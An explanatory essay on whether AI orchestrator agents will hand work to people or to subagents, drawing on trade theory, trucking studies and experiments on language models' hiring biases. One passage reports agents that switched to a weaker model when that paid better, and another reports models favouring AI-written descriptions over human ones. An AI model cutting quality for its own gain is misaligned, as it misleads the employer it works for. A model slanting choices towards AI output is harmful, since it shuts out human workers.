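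That second step also depends on wages. In an extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience. For example, an expert with twice the experience might finish a check in half the time but charge 2.8 times as much for that time, so the check costs about 40 percent more. By the same formula, a less experienced profession would charge less per check. The warning about juniors therefore holds only if wages respond less strongly to experience, or if scarcity pushes wages up.

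### Why a better worker might still trade

A much older argument, based on the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade between countries, predicts that people will keep some work even if AI is better at everything. *AI Job Loss and the Limits of Comparative Advantage* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that people have used this argument to calm fears of automation and offshoring for two centuries.

Suppose the bike firm's agent and a human technician can each collect prices or check whether a bike model meets Danish road rules. Their hourly output is as follows.

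| Worker | Prices per hour | Rule checks per hour | Prices given up per rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Technician | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The agent is faster at both tasks, but it could collect ten prices in the time it takes to do one rule check, while the technician could collect only one, so she has a comparative advantage in rule checks. If she spends an hour doing four of them, she frees 24 minutes of the agent's time, in which it can collect 40 prices worth $20 at $0.50 each. Collecting prices herself would earn her $2 an hour, so any fee between $2 and $20 for the hour leaves both sides better off.

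Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the theory of comparative advantage to radiologists. The computing power needed for a task that requires a lot of context could diagnose thousands of other scans instead, so it makes sense to leave that task to the radiologist. Econlib adds that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains.

The comparative advantage argument assumes that the agent's time is scarce. If the firm can start another copy for $3 an hour in computing charges, the technician's hour of rule checks saves only 24 minutes of computing, or $1.20, and the firm won't pay her more than that. Trade may still be possible at this price, but nobody in Denmark could live on it. Ricardo's model compares trading with not trading, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains, and a worker can gain from trade and still earn too little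 to live on.

Restrepo (2025), whose model Catalini and colleagues summarise, finds a similar link between pay and computing for the whole economy. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a person's skills. A person's earnings therefore depend on how scarce computing power remains and what else it could be used for. Total wages end up no lower than before such AI, but labour's share of income tends towards zero.

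*Comparative Advantage and AI* points out a further assumption, that each side must be able to choose to be left alone. This mostly holds for a freelancer who can turn down an orchestrator's offer. It is less reassuring for an employee whose salary the firm could spend on computing instead.

### The cost of dealing with people

The gain from trade must also exceed the cost of arranging it. In the example above, suppose the agent must spend six minutes talking to the technician for each hour she works. It could have collected ten prices in that time, together worth $5, so $15 of the $20 gain remains.

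If the agent becomes ten times faster at both tasks, the technician's four rule checks free only 2.4 minutes of its time, but it can still collect 40 prices in those minutes, so the gain stays at $20. The conversation still takes six minutes because she speaks no faster, and the agent could have collected 100 prices, worth $50, in that time. The firm would therefore lose $30 by using her, before paying her. Her comparative advantage is as large as before, since the agent still gives up ten prices for every rule check and she gives up only one.

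This result holds only if the conversation keeps the agent from doing other work. An agent that can work on something else while it waits for her answer loses much less. Writing a brief for her isn't a problem either, since an agent that is ten times faster also writes the brief ten times faster. The loss comes from steps that hold the agent to human speed.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that humans don't trade with ants mainly because nobody can communicate with them. Ants could do plenty that people would pay for, she says, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects off crops. People who expect advanced AI to have no use for humans sometimes cite the lack of trade with ants, but Grace thinks the comparison fails because AI systems can talk to people.

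Her explanation also suggests how trade with people could end. Ants have useful skills but get no work because there is no practical way to deal with them. Critics of the comparative-advantage argument reply that even though people can talk, an AI might spend more on sending requests to slow-thinking people, waiting for answers and testing the work than the work is worth. People are far easier to deal with than ants, so the objection is strongest for small tasks, since a brief for a $5 job can take as long to write as one for a $500 job.

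If the orchestrator estimates these costs correctly, the result is cost-based exclusion. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because its standard version assumes that trading is free.

### Larger firms or smaller ones

Coordination costs also help determine the size of firms. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) return to the old question of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Economists' answers include the difficulty of passing on knowledge, since people can put only part of what they know into words, and the need to give workers incentives, since most people dislike work to some degree. Hadfield and Koh write that these obstacles "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk.

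Without those obstacles, firms could grow much larger. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate across many industries.

They also raise the possibility that AI agents will work better with one another than with people, perhaps because agents can monitor other agents that act too fast for a person to follow. An orchestrator would then have a reason to prefer a subagent to a person who does the task equally well when working alone.

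People might also lose the final review of decisions. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Zhong (2025) in which several workers handle a decision in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. The worker with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. A lawyer who corrects 60 percent of errors and introduces one 3 percent of the time has a ratio of 20. A subagent that corrects 50 percent and introduces one 2 percent of the time has a ratio of 25, so the subagent should review the lawyer's decision.

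Hadfield and Koh present much of this as open questions for economists. The case for very large firms assumes that agents coordinate cheaply and don't work against their employer. Sreenivas and Larson's agents used a weaker model when that paid better, which suggests the assumption is least likely to hold when agents belong to different owners.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect the opposite change in fields where knowledge moves quickly. Connecting each of 20 services directly to every other means maintaining 190 connections, but 20 are enough if all the services use one shared protocol, a common set of rules for exchanging tasks and results. Firms could then buy work from many small specialists instead of employing them. The prediction holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of specialists who work on it. Klein and Wieczorek founded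 a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

People could lose work whether agents operate inside a giant firm or in a market of small specialists. Inside the firm, easier coordination among agents doesn't make it easier to brief a person. The market can include people only if they can receive and return work through the shared protocol. Freelancers who can't would be excluded by default, however good their work is.

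### When partial automation costs least

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that the cost of accuracy gives people a lasting role. AI systems improve with more data, larger models and more computing power, but with diminishing returns, so the last few errors cost the most to remove. A firm may therefore do best to automate most of a task and leave the rest to people.

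For example, the bike firm might spend $100,000 a year on inspecting photographs of parts. An AI system handles 80 percent of the work, and each time the firm halves the share left to people, it pays another $4,000 a year. Going from 80 to 90 percent saves $10,000 in labour, and going from 90 to 95 percent saves another $5,000. Halving the share again would save only $2,500, less than the $4,000 it would cost, so the firm stops at 95 percent and people keep 5 percent of the work.

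Li and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that such systems could affect, and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task requires. For firms that develop their own systems, automating about 11 percent of the labour cost of these tasks made economic sense. Most of that saving came from partial automation. More human work remained in tasks with many parts and a lot of variety than in simple ones.

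Firms automate more of the work when many of them share a system. If ten firms like the bike maker split the development cost, each halving costs a firm $400, and they continue until the system handles about 99.4 percent of the work. Li and colleagues find that wide deployment makes many more tasks worth automating and leaves only a small remainder for people. Orchestrators are probably closer to this case, because the development cost of the general-purpose models they run on is spread over a huge number of users.

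Partial automation also depends on AI and people being able to share a task without making each other less effective. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone produced better results than AI and people working together.

The remaining human work must also be worth arranging. At 99.4 percent automation, each firm in the example has about $625 of inspection work left for people per year. Keeping a trained inspector available could easily cost more. The firm might then stop using people for the task and either accept a few extra errors or pay for slightly better software.

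## What firms did when monitoring became cheaper

Economists call a firm's choice between giving a job to its own staff and paying an outsider the make-or-buy decision. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms have staff at all, since a market lets anyone hire the best supplier for each task. He answered that buying has costs beyond the price, because the firm must find a supplier, agree on terms and check that the supplier keeps to them. Managing staff has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows, because managers with too much to oversee make mistakes. A firm should therefore stop growing when one more job would cost as much inside as outside. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, calculate that transactions inside US firms are worth roughly as much in total as those on markets.

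An orchestrator that chooses between its own subagent and a freelancer makes a similar decision. Economic models give conflicting predictions about what it will do as monitoring gets cheaper, but firms have been through this change before. The best-documented case is American trucking between 1987 and 1997.

### Two kinds of on-board computer

In the late 1980s, trucking companies began installing on-board computers. The cheaper kind, the trip recorder, cost about $500. It logged speed, sudden braking, idling and the length of every stop, and the dispatcher read the log when the truck returned. The other kind cost $3,000 to $4,000. It kept the same log, but also sent the truck's position to the dispatcher during the trip and let the dispatcher and driver exchange messages. Without it, a driver far from base had to pull over and find a phone every three or four hours.

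The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used the difference between the two devices to separate the effects of monitoring and coordination. A trip recorder improves monitoring, but its data arrive too late to help with scheduling. A tracking system improves both. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), they asked how each device affected whether shippers, the firms with goods to move, used their own trucks or hired an outside carrier.

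Their reasoning starts with the driver's job. Some drivers only drive, while others also unload, sort and store the goods. A driver with both duties can spend too long on the cargo and make up the time by speeding. Arrival times won't show this but a trip recorder will, which makes the broader job easier to manage. Broader jobs suit a shipper's own fleet because no contract can cover every case in which a truck should wait at a loading dock. The truck's owner decides in those cases, so a shipper that hires an outside truck must negotiate each delay.

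Outside carriers are better at keeping trucks full. A truck earns more if it doesn't return empty, and a carrier that serves many shippers has more chances to find a return load. Live tracking makes that search more productive. The search is harder when drivers have other duties, because it's hard to know when a truck will be free. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery within a half-hour window, but needed a window of two to three hours if the driver had a lot of other work.

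Baker and Hubbard therefore expected trip recorders to move hauls towards shippers' own fleets, and the extra features of tracking systems to move them towards outside carriers. They tested this with US Census surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997, which covered about 72,000 tractor-trailers. The surveys didn't follow the same trucks over time, so they used home state, cargo, trailer and distance to sort trucks into narrow groups, such as New Jersey tankers that carry chemicals over long distances. For 2,773 groups, they compared the change in computer use with the change in the share of trucks belonging to outside carriers. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed differences between groups, such as regular routes that might always have favoured both private fleets and trip recorders.

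Almost no trucks had an on-board computer in 1987, but 19 percent had one by 1992 and 34 percent by 1997. Both predictions held, and the estimates imply the following shifts.

| Change on 20 percent of a group's trucks | Shift in truck ownership |
|---|---|
| No computer to trip recorder | About 2 percentage points towards shippers' own fleets |
| Trip recorder to tracking system | About 3 points towards outside carriers |
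| No computer to tracking system | About 1 point towards outside carriers |

The last shift is small because the tracking system's two effects partly cancel out.

If trip recorders matter because they make broad jobs manageable, they should have an effect only for cargo that drivers can usefully handle. Drivers often unload food and mixed cargo at shops. For these goods, having trip recorders on another 20 percent of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 percentage points towards shippers' own fleets. There was almost no shift for raw materials and bulky goods.

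Firms chose which trucks got computers, so some change in a group's business could have caused both the new computers and the new owners. To address this, Baker and Hubbard used reasons for installing a computer that have little to do with who should own the truck. For example, truck owners pay fuel tax according to the miles driven in each state, and a computer makes those miles easier to record. The resulting estimates were consistent with the earlier ones, but too imprecise to separate the effect of monitoring from that of coordination. The total effect is also uncertain. Shippers' own fleets had 52 percent of the trucks in 1997, and without on-board computers they would have had 53 percent by one method and about 60 percent by the other.

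The effects were also slow to appear. They were weak overall between 1987 and 1992, and clear only between 1992 and 1997. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new tool, so early data on orchestrators could understate their eventual effect on who gets work.

### Drivers who owned their trucks

On-board computers also affected whether drivers owned their trucks. An owner-driver has good reason to treat the engine gently because he pays for the wear, while a company driver might prefer to drive fast and take a longer break. But an owner-driver can refuse a load, so a dispatcher who has found a return load for a truck far from home has to bargain with the only driver in the area.

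A trip recorder lets the company see how its drivers treat its trucks. This removes an important advantage of using owner-drivers, but the company must still bargain with them. Baker and Hubbard (2004) therefore predicted in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* that such onboard computers would reduce the number of owner-drivers, especially on long trips, where drivers have the most room to speed and rest.

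The share of tractor-trailers with owner-drivers fell from 14.6 percent in 1987 to 10.1 percent in 1992. It tended to fall further in groups that installed more computers, and Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers. The link was strongest for long trips. It was also stronger for types of trailer that can usually find a return load, where a driver's right to refuse causes the most trouble.

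Fuel use suggests that the computers changed how people drove. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than trucks without computers when company drivers drove them, and 0.13 miles further when their owners did. Mechanics also use the recorders' data, so better maintenance might explain the owner-drivers' gain. If so, better driving would account for the other 0.16 miles per gallon or so of the company drivers' gain, saving about $620 a year on a truck that covers 100,000 miles with fuel at $1 a gallon. But the difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant.

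The ownership result also depends partly on the method. One main estimate uses only the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. A second, which adjusts for small samples, covers all 3,676 groups and supports it. But a simpler calculation over all the groups finds an effect close to zero. Baker and Hubbard think this last estimate is too low because nearly half of the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so their share of owner-drivers could not fall.

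### Watching the work and measuring the result

In trucking, better monitoring brought work inside the firm. Studies of sales staff appear to find the reverse. *Integration of the Sales Force* (Anderson and Schmittlein, 1984) found that electronics companies tend to employ salespeople directly when their work is hard to measure, a pattern that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite. Companies were also more likely to do so when the job required investments, such as training, that would be worth less at another company. The frequency of transactions didn't have the effect the theory predicted.

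Erin Anderson's follow-up study, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), found the same pattern in data from 13 manufacturers and 159 US sales districts, and explained it as a switch from commission to supervision. Firms brought sales work in-house because it was difficult to measure, whereas they brought truck ownership in-house because monitoring had become easier.

Lafontaine and Slade reconcile these results by separating two things a firm can observe. Sales figures measure a worker's results. A trip recorder, or an inspector who visits a restaurant, shows the worker's behaviour. In the simplest version of their model, the best commission rate is

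1 / (1 + rσ² + σ²/τ²).

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in results as a measure of effort, and τ² is the noise in the firm's observations of the worker's behaviour. A worker on a high rate is like an independent contractor, and one on a low rate is like an employee on a wage.

Better monitoring can lower or raise the best commission, depending on whether the firm gets better at measuring behaviour or results. Suppose r is 0.5 and both kinds of noise equal 1, so the best commission is 40 percent. If the firm measures behaviour more accurately and τ² falls to 0.25, the best commission drops to 18 percent. If it measures results more accurately instead and σ² falls to 0.25, the best commission rises to 73 percent.

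The evidence fits this account well. Lafontaine and Slade list twelve studies of behaviour monitoring, including the two on trucking, and all find that firms rely more on outsiders where behaviour is costly to observe. Taco Bell, for example, was more likely to leave restaurants far from its monitoring headquarters to franchisees, independent owners who use the chain's name.

The bike firm's orchestrator could improve in either way. If it gets better at verifying a finished price table, it can pay by result and needs little information about who made the table or how, which would make it easier to buy from outsiders such as freelancers and other companies' agents. If it can follow the interviewer's calls through transcripts, it can offer her a flat fee for the afternoon and still detect whether she skips the follow-up questions. It couldn't make use of this second improvement if its software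 supported only payment by result.

Pierre Azoulay's (2004) study of drug companies, which Lafontaine and Slade describe, found that the companies outsourced clinical trials that mainly produced data and kept in-house the trials that also required them to develop knowledge. Azoulay argues that strong incentives suit data production but would upset the balance between producing data and developing knowledge in the other trials.

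### Which predictions hold up

Across industries, Lafontaine and Slade find good support for the idea that whoever's effort matters most should have the strongest incentives. Chains tend to use independent owners where a local manager's effort is important, and to run outlets themselves where the value of the brand matters more. Lafontaine and Slade also find strong support for the idea that firms make for themselves what requires specialised investments. One kind of specialisation is in timing, where a worker or machine must be available at a particular moment and its absence can hold up everything else, as the interviewer's absence can hold up the bike report.

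Most studies find that riskier work is more often done by independents, and the few exceptions aren't statistically significant. This contradicts the theory that firms should take over riskier work because they can bear losses more easily than a single worker can. Independents may respond more to local conditions, which makes their sales vary more, or people who mind risk less may choose riskier businesses. Either way, models that base pay on a worker's dislike of risk are a weak guide to which uncertain tasks an orchestrator will keep for its subagents.

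Lafontaine and Slade also warn that the results may be too consistent, since papers that confirm a theory might be easier to publish. Many studies measure concepts such as difficulty of evaluation by asking managers. Most also treat each make-or-buy decision separately, although decisions about parts of the same product can affect one another. The decisions in the bike report do, since replacing the lawyer saves no time until the orchestrator also replaces the interviewer.

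The survey concludes that firms' decisions about what to do themselves are usually efficient for both the firms and their customers. This gives some reason to expect a firm would notice if its orchestrator kept choosing the wrong workers. But the conclusion is about prices, costs and quality, and a decision that is good for customers may still leave some workers without jobs.

### From drivers to subagents

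All of these studies compare arrangements in which a human drove the truck, whether the shipper, the carrier or the driver owned it. Cheaper monitoring changed who employed drivers and on what terms, but the studies don't suggest that it removed the need for them. An orchestrator can also use a subagent, which is already cheap to monitor, so the trucking results can't show what share of its work would go to people.

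The evidence from firms suggests that better monitoring can make it worthwhile to give people broader jobs. AI could have that effect if it lowers the cost of checking people's work, and not just the cost of replacing them. In the $100 example, the lawyer is a better choice than the subagent only if an undetected mistake costs more than about $173 extra. If AI tools cut the cost of briefing, checking and delay from $20 to $5, that threshold falls to about $73, and the lawyer gets more of the work.

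But the same tools may also catch more of the subagent's mistakes. If they catch half of all failures, whether the lawyer's or the subagent's, and whoever failed tries again each time, the threshold rises to about $209. The lawyer would then get less work than before, even though she would cost less to use. The effect of cheaper checking therefore depends on whether it mainly reduces the overhead of using people or the damage from subagents' errors.

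The tracking systems made outside carriers more attractive by making it easier to match trucks with loads. A capable orchestrator might likewise make it easier to combine work from many outsiders. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) makes this argument about software for fields such as accounting and law. Customers used to buy complete packages because connecting separate parts was too much trouble, but they have less reason to pay for the whole package now that an agent can connect the parts.

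Hydari and Muzaffar add that whoever runs the orchestrator can then decide which outside service it tries first, and can replace a service with its own version. In trucking, a carrier that was good at finding loads still needed a driver, whereas the suppliers an orchestrator finds may all be software. Hydari and Muzaffar expect customers to keep paying for a licensed accountant or lawyer who puts their name to the conclusion, but that person may only approve the work. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often orchestrators choose human suppliers.

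### No record, no job

An orchestrator that uses freelancers will often hire strangers, so it has to rely on their records. A newcomer has no record, so she doesn't get the jobs she needs to build one, which is known as the cold-start problem.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais tested how much a first work record helps people find more work. She hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and gave them public ratings, some brief and some detailed. These workers later had more success finding work than those she didn't hire, and detailed ratings helped more than brief ones. Because she chose at random, the difference can't be due to her picking better applicants. Some capable people had evidently been short of work because employers knew too little about them.

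A variation on the lawyer example shows why employers don't solve this problem themselves. Suppose the bike firm's orchestrator has a series of small legal questions, each worth $100 if answered correctly. The subagent again nets $77 per question on average. Half of the new lawyers on a platform answer correctly 95 percent of the time, and the other half 65 percent. Using a lawyer costs $10 per question, a $6 fee plus $4 for briefing, checking and delay, so a good lawyer is worth $85 and a weak one $55. Since the orchestrator can't tell them apart, it values a newcomer at $70, $7 less than the subagent. Even if she worked for free, she would be worth only $76.

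If a single job could reveal her ability, trying her would cost $7. She has an even chance of being good, and if she is, she would beat the subagent by $8 on every later question. On average, the trial would pay for itself after two more questions. But if her rating is public, other clients can also see that she is good, and she can raise her fee until the $8 advantage is gone. The client who paid for the trial would then get nothing back. In Pallais's explanation, too, the first employer pays to discover a worker's ability but the worker gets the benefit, so employers try too few newcomers.

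Subagents have a much milder cold-start problem because one copy's test results apply to the others, while each lawyer has to be tested separately. Competition from subagents could therefore make it harder for people to get a first job, even if the subagents are only average. This would look like cost-based exclusion because each client would be deciding correctly given what it knows, but clients as a group would gain from trying more people. A company whose orchestrator serves thousands of clients could spread the cost of trying people by pooling what it learns, for example from trial tasks.

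Intermediaries can also help inexperienced workers get hired. Stanton and Thomas (2016), in *Landing the First Job*, studied agencies that represent freelancers in an online market. Inexperienced workers with an agency were more likely to find a job, and earned more at first, than similar workers without one. The advantage shrank once good independent workers had earned public ratings, so an agency's reputation had evidently substituted for the missing record. An orchestrator that looks only at individual ratings would miss that information and might reject a newcomer whom a human client would have been willing to try.

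Both studies predate AI agents, so the newcomers were competing with other people. The studies show that missing information can keep capable people out of work, but they don't measure how much a cheap, well-tested subagent would worsen the problem.

### Contractors and suppliers that lost work to AI

There is little direct evidence so far on firms that replace outside suppliers with agents, and much of it concerns software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, which gathered 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The figure doesn't show how much money suppliers lost, since a firm that skipped one small subscription counts as much as one that dropped a major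 system.

The market data Malo and colleagues collected don't yet show a broad move away from suppliers. Purchased software's share of US investment grew, as did installations of the commercial products they tracked. Customers may be building small tools while still buying large ones. It may also be too early to see the change, as it was in trucking in 1992.

Firms that build their own software may still need a human expert. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. When a firm builds software this way, an outside supplier could lose a sale while someone inside the firm gains work, so a study that counted only lost contracts would overstate the loss of human work.

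The sharpest fall that Malo and colleagues report is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. New questions peaked at 207,000 a month in March 2014 and fell to 986 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation, but Malo and colleagues cite research by del Rio-Chanona and others (2024) that found a further drop after ChatGPT's release relative to comparison forums. Stack Overflow's answers are free, so users didn't switch to AI to save money. The effort of writing a question and the wait for a stranger's reply probably mattered more, and an orchestrator also has to write a request and wait for a reply when it asks a person for help.

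Evidence on paid freelance work shows a similar pattern. Malo and colleagues cite a study by Demirci and others (2025), which found that demand for freelance work that is easier to automate fell relative to demand for work that requires manual skills. This bears more directly on who gets tasks, but it measures the choices of human clients, who had to decide for themselves whether to use AI. It also doesn't show what happened to the work freelancers lost. A client who stops hiring freelance writers may have given the work to an agent, asked an employee to do it with a chatbot, or dropped it.

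## Experiments in which language models choose between people and machines

The clients who cut back on freelancers were people, and an orchestrator might choose differently. Researchers can examine a language model's choices for biased exclusion more closely than a shipper's, because they can offer the model the same choice hundreds of times and change a single detail. In many cases they also know how good each option is, so they can tell when the model picks the wrong one.

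In the experiments so far, a prompt describes two or more options and the model picks one. The model does not have to run a project or brief anyone.

### Trust in experts, bets on algorithms

People often distrust a computer's prediction even when it is more accurate than a human expert's. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion and the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight language models from 2024 for both. Each model rated, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The expert was suited to the task, such as a pilot for flying a plane or a cardiologist for diagnosing a disease. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

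The researchers then had the same models bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm to get the next prediction right. Each prompt showed ten past predictions by each, along with the actual outcomes. In half of the trials the expert was 90 percent accurate and the algorithm 50 percent, and in the other half the figures were reversed. A model that relied only on these records would therefore back the expert about half of the time. Instead, the models as a group favoured the algorithm in all six prediction tasks. When the question was whether an offender would commit another crime, they backed the algorithm about 70 percent of the time.

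In 35 of the 48 model-task pairs, the language model was significantly more likely to back the stronger predictor when that predictor was the algorithm. The opposite was true in three pairs, and the other ten showed no clear difference. The bias was strongest in the smaller language models, based on probabilities from the researchers' statistical model.

| Models tested | Backs the expert when the expert is stronger | Backs the algorithm when the algorithm is stronger |
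|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

A model could reasonably infer something from the label, but only a very strong prior belief would justify these bets. Suppose the expert got nine of the ten cases right and the algorithm got five. Someone who started with no view would be about 97 percent sure that the expert was better. Betting on the algorithm would make sense only for someone who started out believing, at odds of more than 30 to 1, that it was better. The models' trust ratings, however, favoured human experts. When Bo and colleagues labelled both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference, so the human expert label probably caused the difference.

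In January 2026 the researchers repeated the experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were much better at reading the records and still favoured the algorithm slightly, though the result was borderline (p = 0.06). Stated trust had moved in the algorithm's favour. The average ratings were now close to equal, but all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would predict.

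An orchestrator built on a recent model would therefore probably choose well between a lawyer and a subagent if it had a clear record of each one's past work. It may do worse when it has no record and must rely on a general impression, as it would with a freelancer on her first job. The rating experiment is closer to that situation, and in it the newer models favored people less than older models did.

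General impressions can also be wrong in AI's favour. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for real jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimates by about 10 percent, while the real pay gap between the matched jobs was less than 3 percent. This shows that a model's estimates can be too generous to things associated with AI. It isn't evidence that models prefer machines to people, because the inflated estimates were for people who work on AI.

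The "algorithm" in the betting experiment also differs from a subagent, because it makes yes-or-no predictions, whereas a subagent might write a legal paragraph. The 2024 models rated the algorithm less trustworthy when Bo and colleagues called it an "LLM agent" (an agent that runs on a language model), and more trustworthy when they called it an expert algorithm. The researchers tried these labels only in the ratings, so the effect on bets is unknown.

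### Accuracy and the worker's enjoyment

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people and 21 language models to act as managers and assign projects to either a human employee or an AI system. For each project, the manager saw the difference in expected accuracy between the employee and the AI, which ranged from 35 points in the AI's favour to 35 points in the employee's. The manager also saw how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with her usual work, on a scale from −100 (much less) to +100 (much more).

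The researchers summarised the choices with the formula

P(human) = σ(β₀ + β₁Δ + β₂ρ).

P(human) is the chance that the employee gets the project, Δ is her accuracy minus the AI's, and ρ is her enjoyment score. σ turns any number into a probability. The weights β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly accuracy and enjoyment affect the manager's choice, and β₀ measures any tendency to choose one type of worker that accuracy and enjoyment don't explain.

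Dividing β₁ by β₂ gives an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy. For the 200 people in the first experiment, the rate was 3.46. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the employee needed about 35 points of enjoyment to be as likely as the AI to get the project, assuming no other preference between them.

A manager may also give work to a machine because the employee would not enjoy it. The exchange rate was 3.01 for projects the employee would enjoy less than her usual work and 4.05 for those she would enjoy more, so the managers gave more weight to sparing her a bad task than to offering her a good one. The lawyer in the $100 example is 15 points more accurate than the subagent, but a manager with the lower exchange rate would still give her paragraph to the subagent if she rated the task more than about 45 points less enjoyable than her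 usual work.

Most of the language models also gave up some accuracy to benefit the employee. Eight gave accuracy significantly more weight than people did, with exchange rates from about 4 to 25, and five gave it significantly less. GPT-5 usually picked the more accurate worker. Grok 4.20 mostly gave the employee a project only if she was both better at it and likely to enjoy it, which leaves her with much less work than either condition alone would.

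In the second experiment, each project also had a label showing its importance to the organisation. These labels changed the models' choices far more than people's.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate at low stakes | 2.96 | Lower than people's in 17 of 21 models |
| Exchange rate at high stakes | 6.11 | Higher than people's in 19 of 21 models |
| Typical rise from low to high stakes | 3.2 | 18.1 |

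At high stakes, 11 of the 21 models had exchange rates above 20. The smallest accuracy gap in the experiment was 5 points and the highest enjoyment score was 100, so these models in effect chose on accuracy alone. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment.

For important work, language models that follow accuracy alone would favour a person who is better at the task, even if she dislikes it, but would replace her as soon as the AI became slightly more accurate. This resembles the sudden switch in Huang and colleagues' model. By contrast, a human manager with an exchange rate of 6.11 might leave a high-stakes project with an employee who is 5 points less accurate than the AI, provided her enjoyment of it exceeds about 31 points.

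In the experiment, the researchers stated the stakes in the prompt. An orchestrator would usually have to judge them itself, and because the models are so sensitive to one word, that judgement could decide who gets the work. The models also seem to find high-stakes choices easier. Of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure, nine wrote shorter reasoning about high-stakes projects than about low-stakes ones, perhaps because they stopped weighing enjoyment against accuracy when the stakes were high.

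The clearest test for bias would be a project on which both workers are equally accurate and which the employee likes as much as her usual work. The formula then gives her the project with probability σ(β₀). If β₀ is zero, each worker gets half of these projects. If it is −0.5, the AI gets about 62 percent of them, even though neither accuracy nor enjoyment favors it. Collins and colleagues include β₀ in their formula but don't report its value for people or for any model. Their results therefore show how models weigh accuracy against enjoyment, but not whether the models would prefer the AI when the two workers are equally good.

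### Choosing by the description

An orchestrator may have to choose a worker based on little more than a description. In the markets that Tomašev and colleagues favour, agents and people would bid for tasks, and the orchestrator would read their pitches before seeing any work. A freelancer might write her own pitch, while a language model would write an agent's.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choice depends on who wrote the description. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, as if deciding which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy. The researchers presented every pair in both orders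 because models often favour whichever option comes first.

They also gave the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human research assistants, who didn't know which texts came from a model and could say they had no preference. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
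|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. By that measure, the bias was very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. But only 13 human assistants took part, six for each type of item, so the estimates of people's preferences are rough. The gap for products is so wide that it would probably remain with a larger group. The gaps of 11 to 17 points for papers and 12 points for GPT-4's film summaries are less certain.

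*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a published letter, questions whether the models' preference for model-written text was a bias against humans. The prompts never identified the authors, so the models may have favored a certain style. Model-written text might also be clearer and more polished, in which case choosing it could be efficient rather than prejudiced.

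In *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), the researchers answered that the human texts weren't careless, since they came from real shop listings, published abstracts and Wikipedia. They added that if the models' texts were better in a way that matters to readers, the human assistants should have preferred them as strongly as the models did. The researchers accepted that the models might be reacting to style, but argued that this would still be an error, because a description's style doesn't make the product better.

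That reply is convincing for products. For a freelancer, whether models react to style or identity matters mainly because it affects what she can do about the bias. If they react to style, she can have a language model rewrite her pitch. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this help a "gate tax", since people would have to pay it just to get equal consideration. The cost would be small for an established lawyer but might deter someone looking for a first job.

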